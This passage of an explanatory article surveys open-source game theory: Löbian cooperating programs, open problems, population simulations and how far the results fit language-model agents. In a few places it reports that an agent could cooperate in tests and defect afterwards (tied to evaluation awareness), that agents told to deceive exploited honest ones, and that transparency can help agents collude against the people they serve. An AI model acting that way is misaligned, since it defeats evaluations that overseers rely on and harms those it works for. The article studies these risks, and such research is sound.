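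In other cases the outcome depends on how hard it is for a proof system to show that it has no *short* contradiction. A consistent system can always prove that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols, since this is a finite check, even though it can't prove that it has no contradiction at all. The length of the proof must be at least n to some small positive power, and Pavel Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) cites an upper bound that is polynomial in n. It is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough for the proof, and these match-ups depend on that.

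When CUPOD plays CIMCIC, three outcomes are possible, because CUPOD can't defect while CIMCIC cooperates. If CIMCIC can prove its conditional within k symbols, both cooperate. If it can't, but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved that either search could succeed only if the system can show, in a proof of about k symbols, that no contradiction can be derived in up to nearly k symbols.

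A bounded PrudentBot has the same problem. It runs the same two checks with a budget of k symbols each, but the second check needs a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector. DUPOC defects in that case only because its proof search fails. The bounded PrudentBot has to prove this within its budget, without the stronger axioms that the unbounded version relies on.

If proofs of failure don't fit within the budget for its second check, the bounded PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs in Duclaux and colleagues' tests, including its own copy. If they do fit, it cooperates with itself, DUPOC, CIMCIC and one other program. A larger budget might help, because the upper bound on proof length is polynomial, but two copies would then also have to reason about each other's larger searches. Opponents with stronger axioms could be harder still. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial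 length is enough when the system giving the proof is sufficiently weaker than the one whose consistency it must prove.

### The ten open problems

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems in 2022. By November 2026 they stood as follows.

| | Problem | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself, without a self-referring sentence | Open |
| 2 | Find when a population containing DUPOCs evolves so that every agent rewards legible cooperation | Simulations only |
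| 3 | DUPOC against CUPOD | Solved: D, C |
| 4 | Run DUPOC against itself on an ordinary computer | Open |
| 5 | CUPOD against CIMCIC | Reduced to the length of consistency proofs |
| 6 | DUPOC against DIMCID | Solved: D, D |
| 7 | Track proof lengths throughout the logic of provability | Open |
| 8 | Make the software for modal agents report the proof lengths they need | Open |
| 9 | Bounded PrudentBot | Exists; its partners depend on the length of consistency proofs |
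| 10 | Design an agent for a game with a third, more harmful action | Open |

The answer to problem 6 follows from the result that DIMCID always defects. DUPOC finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, so DUPOC defects too. The solution to problem 3 holds for the proof system Duclaux and colleagues built, but in a system without exact symmetry, the lengths of mirrored proofs could differ slightly.

Problems 4, 7 and 8 all concern specific numbers. Levine (2026) poses the underlying question in *Math for AI safety*: if a proof that a statement is self-fulfilling has k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of the statement itself need? A designer could use an answer with explicit constants to set DUPOC's budget. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two fully written-out programs, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

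Problem 10 adds an action called encroachment, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The agent should aim for mutual cooperation, settle for mutual defection if that fails, and encroach only as a last resort. Its search for mutual defection has to account for the failed search for mutual cooperation, so it may well face the same difficulty as problem 5.

### Which programs take over a population?

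Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs. Four were DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The other four run their opponent's code against simple test programs. One of these, TitForTatBot, plays whatever its opponent plays against an unconditional cooperator. Programs meet at random. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. A program's share of the population grows when it scores above the population average.

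All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, with a final share of at least 15%, and in 955 it shared the population with the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot. If a fraction c of a population cooperates unconditionally and the rest is DUPOC, a defector earns 3c on average and everyone else earns 2. DUPOC therefore keeps defectors out as long as unconditional cooperators make up less than two-thirds of the population.

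This is encouraging for problem 2 but doesn't quite meet its requirements. TitForTatBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against one of the other simulating programs that provably cooperates with it. So most of these populations reached full cooperation while keeping a program that doesn't always reward legible cooperation.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. A rare DUPOC among defectors earns 0 against them, as they do against each other. It does better only when it meets another DUPOC, so it spreads very slowly. Adding two "troll" programs to the original eight reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. One of the trolls cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, which raises the defectors' payoffs. With only the original eight programs, the share is 95.9% if proofs of failed searches turn out to fit within the budget.

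The simulations deduct nothing from payoffs for computation, which favours DUPOC because its search takes the most computation. Suppose each search reduced its payoff by a small amount s. In a population of defectors, DUPOC would then do worse than the defectors until its share of the population exceeded s/2, so mutual defection would resist small invasions. Critch and colleagues had asked for population studies that account for the computation agents use.

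### The cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues mean their programs to model organisations as well as software, with policies, culture and staff in the place of source code. Suppose two institutions have each adopted the DUPOC-like policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. Representatives of each inspect the other, and both sign a document with the inspection records attached. Critch and colleagues call it a cooperative affidavit. It argues roughly as follows:

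1. This document and its records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. The members of each institution can read it, so they can tell that the other will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policy is to cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Both will therefore cooperate.

The affidavit is openly circular and, unlike a contract, has no means of enforcement. Cooperation comes mostly from the policy changes and inspections, which the document only prompts. Critch later used Payor's lemma to make a similar argument for groups of people.

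Social scientists have long studied predictions that come true because people believe them, such as teachers' expectations of their pupils and runs on a currency. Economic models of these predictions usually involve repeated interaction or assume that the players somehow know each other's strategies. Critch and colleagues offer a mechanism that works in a single encounter. They also quote the economist Paul Krugman's warning that crises caused by expectations are very hard to distinguish from crises that were coming anyway.

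Two institutions with CUPOD-like policies may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to be sure that it will defect. If they then let each other see how they work, a prediction of defection could be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to move from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies before revealing their inner workings, deliberately or not.

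### How much of this carries over to institutions?

For programs, the case for this advice is stronger now than it was in 2022. With the payoffs used at the start (3, 2, 1 and 0), a designer facing CUPOD gets 3 by submitting DUPOC and 1 by submitting CUPOD. Facing DUPOC, she gets 2 by submitting DUPOC and 0 by submitting CUPOD. DUPOC is therefore the better choice against either program. But if only one designer submits DUPOC, her program defects while the other cooperates, so the advice leads to mutual cooperation only when both follow it.

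Applying results about programs to institutions is an analogy. The weakest part of the affidavit is its first line, which simply states that its prediction is self-fulfilling, whereas the bounded Löb theorem derives its prediction from the programs' code. Problem 1, which is still open, is whether a formal proof can have the same structure and begin with the statement that it is itself a proof of the conclusion. Even the affidavit's mathematical counterpart is therefore a conjecture.

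Critch and colleagues say the theorems require a reasoner to have a language that can express numbers and computable procedures, a way of deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to refer to those derivations and the effort they take. They argue that any sufficiently general reasoner could have all this, and people in an institution arguably do. It is harder for an institution to have a rule that determines what it does. Unlike a program, which can't depart from its code, a board can read the affidavit, conclude that the partner will cooperate, and vote to defect. To rule this out, the inspection records would have to show that nobody can override the policy between the inspection and the decision.

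People have only partial access to each other's intentions, as Levine points out, and they use contracts, treaties and audits to make commitments credible. The affidavit includes an audit but no contract, which seems reasonable only for institutions whose policies are very hard to override.

The members would also have to follow the Löbian argument, which nearly all the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked had missed. Two DUPOC-like institutions whose members missed it too would probably fail to cooperate unless someone gave them the affidavit. By the same reasoning, two CUPOD-like institutions would keep cooperating after opening their books, because their members would see no proof of defection. They might still stop cooperating if an inspection found real plans to defect, but Löb's theorem isn't needed to explain that.

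### Is this much transparency realistic?

Critch and colleagues argue that standard game theory already assumes a good deal of transparency, in reply to the objection that ordinary institutions see too little of each other for these results to matter. To play a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game, the players need some reason to expect each other's strategies. A mediator can recommend an equilibrium, but each player must still believe that the other will follow the recommendation, and that the other believes the same of her. If they reach this understanding by talking, each has learned something about how the other decides. Critch and colleagues ask why the players shouldn't use the same channel to reveal commitments, and so reach outcomes better than the Nash equilibrium.

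This is plausible for games with several equilibria, where players have to work out what the others will do. It is much less plausible for the Prisoner's Dilemma, their main example, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players can both defect without knowing anything about each other. Expectations can also come from custom. Drivers, for example, keep to the right because others usually do, without ever inspecting how those others decide. Conditional cooperation requires more knowledge. Each player has to know how the other would respond to a change in its own policy, and has to know that the other can't secretly change its policy afterwards.

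## How far do the results apply to real AI agents?

The theorems assume that each program can see the other's code, that this code is what runs, that the program reading it can work out what it will do, and that nobody can change it afterwards. Short programs written for the purpose can meet all four conditions, but an AI agent built on a large language model meets none of them fully.

### The four assumptions

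A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and on the text it receives, including instructions from whoever deploys it. Some developers publish their weights, but many don't, and deployers often keep their instructions private. Oesterheld told Filan that he expects agents usually won't see an opponent's full source code, and that owners may have good reasons to hide it. For example, trading programs already compete on stock markets, and firms don't want competitors to know how their programs work.

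An agent's published code may not be the code it runs. In the model of Critch and colleagues, every agent by definition carries a valid copy of its own source code. But a real company could publish one set of weights and run another, or add a private instruction to defect. The other side would need to inspect the machine or trust someone who had inspected it.

Reasoning about the code is probably the hardest condition to meet. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a neural network's parameters form a huge unstructured list, and that many different lists produce the same behaviour. Running the network on one input proves what it outputs for that input, but a proof that it cooperates with a whole class of opponents would have to cover inputs that nobody has run. AI agents wrote most of the machine-checked proofs about DUPOC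 and its relatives, so the difficulty lies more in the form of the network than in AI agents' ability to reason about code.

Finally, developers update their models, deployers rewrite the models' instructions, and an agent that keeps notes changes its own input as it works. For a commitment to hold, the version of the agent that the other side reads must stay fixed until both sides have acted.

### Is general reasoning enough?

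Critch and colleagues anticipate the objection that machine-learning systems don't form beliefs by writing formal proofs. They answer that the theorems need only general reasoning abilities. A reasoner that lacks one of these abilities would become more powerful by gaining it, so they see some reason to expect very general agents to behave as the theorems predict. Proving this would require broader definitions of "belief" and "derivation", which they leave to later work.

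Having these abilities would not be enough. DUPOC's proof system proves only true statements, whereas a language model can reach a false conclusion. DUPOC's code also guarantees that it acts on any proof it finds. A language model might defect even after concluding that its partner will cooperate, and the partner can't rule this out by looking at the model's weights. Critch and colleagues do not show that the theorem still holds for agents that reason correctly and act on their conclusions only most of the time.

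Filan treats the proof-based work as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, and hopes something like Löb's theorem holds for such agents, "which it may or may not". Oesterheld agrees and calls this a more metaphorical way to read the results.

### Seeing only how similar the opponent is

An agent may be able to learn something useful about its opponent without reading all of the opponent's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are. It plays one strategy if the number is at or below a threshold and another if the number is above it.

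Suppose each program sees a number, cooperates if that number is at or below its threshold, and defects otherwise. Designers choose only the threshold. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each program and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and each designer earns 2.

If one designer lowers her threshold by 0.1, her program receives a larger difference value and also needs a smaller one to cooperate. It therefore cooperates 80% of the time, while her opponent's program cooperates 90% of the time. She saves 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.2 because her opponent does too, so she gains nothing. If cooperation gave the other player less than twice what the cooperator gives up, she would gain, and the equilibrium would fail. It also fails if the thresholds are too high. With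 both at 1.1, she could lower hers to 1 and defect 10% of the time while her opponent's program still always cooperated.

The paper's main theorem is that, for two players, a suitable measure of difference can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. A further result is that, under certain conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. This excludes lopsided bargains like the one in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. It may also make coordination easier, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The result requires a symmetric game in which each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The measure must be symmetric and lowest between copies, and a player must be able to look very different whatever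 she plans to do, so that a large difference reveals nothing about her action.

The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. The researchers first trained networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated networks. They then trained the networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other, and cooperation could survive this second stage. The result depends on the first stage, so it gives little reason to expect agents to discover similarity-based cooperation by themselves.

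Language model agents already have a crude measure of similarity, because an agent may know that its opponent runs on the same base model. But two copies of a model with different instructions can behave very differently. The measure is useful only if a designer can't make her agent defect without also making it look less similar.

### How much does an agent need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem about this last condition. In their model of partial transparency, each program receives probabilities for which program its opponent might be. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program she submits and whatever it learns, she could for any action substitute a program that plays that action and looks the same to her opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player randomises, are the ordinary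 pure Nash equilibria.

To prove this, suppose one player in a program equilibrium cooperates when defecting would give her a higher payoff. She could switch to a program that looks the same but defects. Her opponent's program would receive the same information as before and act the same way, so she would gain by switching, which can't happen in an equilibrium.

When people can test an agent but not read its code, its designer can make it cooperate in every test and defect afterwards, provided the agent can tell tests from real interactions. More tests don't help unless the real interaction looks like one of them. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when someone is testing them.

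To study the cases in between, they simulated the eight programs from their population study with varying amounts of information about the opponent's identity. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about that identity that the information removes. Each program cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with reaches a required level of confidence.

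When programs require 80% confidence and the information is based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. When programs require 50% confidence, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at transparency 0.14, or at 0.07 if the information is based on the text of the code. Programs that require certainty cooperate fully only at full transparency.

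These thresholds are probably sharp partly because the programs follow an all-or-nothing rule, so a small change in the probabilities can switch a program from defecting to cooperating. The results also assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the proof budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. The programs also have a list of eight possible opponents. Nobody has such a list for language-model agents, so a designer couldn't use 0.48 as a target.

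With partial transparency, DUPOC also loses its main protection and can end up cooperating with a defector. The version of DUPOC for this setting proves that certain possible opponents cooperate, but the actual opponent may not be one of them.

### Private information

Agents can also fail to cooperate because each knows something the other doesn't, such as how strong its position is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) introduces programs that reveal private information only if the other program will use it in an agreed way.

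For example, suppose a patent owner claims 10 million from a manufacturer, and going to court would cost each of them 2 million. She has an 80% chance of winning the whole sum if her evidence is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. Only she knows how strong it is, and the manufacturer considers both equally likely. After costs, she expects to gain 6 million from a trial if her evidence is strong and nothing if it is weak.

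The manufacturer can make one offer. If he offers 6 million, she always accepts and he keeps 4 million. If he offers almost nothing, she accepts when her evidence is weak, which is half the time, and he keeps nearly 10 million. Otherwise she sues, and he expects to end up with nothing. The low offer leaves him with about 5 million on average, so he makes it, and they waste 4 million in court whenever she sues.

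Now both submit programs. Hers reveals the evidence only if his will then offer 7 million for strong evidence and 1 million for weak. They never go to court, she gets about 1 million more in either case, and he averages 6 million instead of 5. Without the programs, if she showed him strong evidence, he could offer 6 million, which leaves her no better off than a trial. She would do worse if the evidence helped him prepare his defence.

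DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem giving conditions under which players can reach efficient outcomes like this without a mediator. They also construct programs that reach these outcomes in approximate equilibrium, meaning that no designer can gain more than a small amount by switching to a different program. In the example, the manufacturer has to be able to check the evidence directly, because he could not learn from an agent's code whether its claim about a document is true.

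### Can language models read strategies?

Before language models could program, attempts to have programs analyse each other's code went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recounts a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. In a later tournament, which Filan entered, many programs just searched their opponents' code for text that, taken alone, would mean "I will cooperate with you".

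Language models do much better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 models on the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. One version of the test removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a random string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

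| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, step-by-step reasoning | Obfuscated code, immediate answer | Obfuscated code, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 79.7 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| o4-mini (always reasons) | – | 87.6 | – | 84.2 |

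These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The models were less accurate at classifying strategies that use randomness. Obfuscation lowered most scores only moderately, which suggests the models were following the logic of the code and not just recognising names.

Suppose a program cooperates only if it judges that its opponent will, and it is right with probability r. With the payoffs used throughout, an opponent earns 2r on average by cooperating and 3 − 2r by defecting, so cooperating earns more when r is above ¾. A program that judges correctly 85% of the time would therefore be accurate enough if its mistakes were random. But an opponent's designer would look for code that the program misjudges, and nobody wrote the 239 strategies to mislead a language model.

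The test also doesn't measure everything a conditional cooperator needs to know. It classes both tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator as cooperative, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can tell which opponents punish defection.

### Can they write them?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose two points. Each experiment had ten stages of ten rounds, and the researchers ran it ten times for each pairing. Between stages, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

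The agents responded to what they read. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program. Honest agents mostly wrote defences, while deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. The deceptive agents exploited the honest ones, but only moderately.

However, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which responds to past moves and does not require access to code. The cooperation in this experiment may therefore be due more to repeated play than to the programs' ability to read each other's code.

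The researchers also used the average payoffs to calculate which types of agent would spread through a population. Transparency doesn't guarantee that honest agents win. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

These agents are also only partly transparent. An opponent can read an agent's short Python file, but not the language model that wrote the file and may replace it at the next stage. A deployed agent that chooses its actions directly has no such file. To get the benefits of transparency, its owner would have to make it let a readable program decide and then act on the result.

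### Language models as interpreters

Lin and colleagues propose this kind of substitution. Their agents' policies are source code instead of neural networks, and a language model acts as an approximate interpreter. The model reads the opponent's code, predicts what that code will do, and writes a program in response. The method then improves this program over several attempts, using written feedback on its payoffs and on whether it runs correctly. The agents take turns, each revising its code while the other's stays fixed.

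Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. This shows that a language model can read code well enough to choose a useful response. But players in coordination games largely want the same thing, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether reading code can stop an agent from defecting when it would gain by defecting.

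Glass replaces the code with plain English. He argues that if a program mainly sends the opponent's code to a language model and acts on the summary, the players might as well submit descriptions of their strategies. In his game, one player, the dictator, holds 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short text, and the dictator can see the recipient's. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

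Glass sets utilities so that an agent gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, scored highest with 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that never shares scored 40.4. For each of these two, some other strategy in the tournament does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

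The same circularity arises when two Mirrors meet. Both sharing and both refusing are consistent outcomes, and no theorem settles which one occurs here. The language model acting as judge chose sharing, partly because the strategy resembles tit for tat. Glass acknowledges that this choice depended on the judge rather than the strategies, so a different judge could in principle have chosen refusal.

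In practice the judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus 4.6 in 78, although another Claude model had to replace Fable 5 in eight cases. The disagreements concerned strategies that judge how a recipient treats third parties. Two such strategies can also refuse to share with each other. One refuses to share with unconditional cooperators because they subsidise defectors, and the other punishes anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators.

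The experiment shows that language models can apply conditional strategies fairly consistently without formal proofs. In the experiment, the judge carries out each player's published text, so the text determines what the player does. But a deployed agent could publish Mirror's text and then keep everything.

### Where this leaves the research

Several research agendas on cooperation between AI systems include these ideas. Jesse Clifton's 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk treats open-source game theory as part of the problem of how AI systems can make credible promises and threats. Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) calls for a game theory of advanced AI agents, which differ from the players in ordinary game theory partly because others may be able to read or simulate them. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers a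 wider set of dangers, including failures of commitment and trust.

In February 2026, Oesterheld told Filan that program games could be quite a literal model of some future interactions. A charity might publish the code that decides how it donates. But he doubted that anyone could prove things about many practical programs. He saw partial information as a natural next step, and language models as a way to study it, since one agent might know another's instructions but be unable to do much with its weights. He suggested that having less information might even help, because it could leave fewer equilibria to choose among.

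Cooperation between agents can harm others, as when firms fix prices. Transparency that helps agents keep their promises to each other can also help them collude against the people they are supposed to serve.
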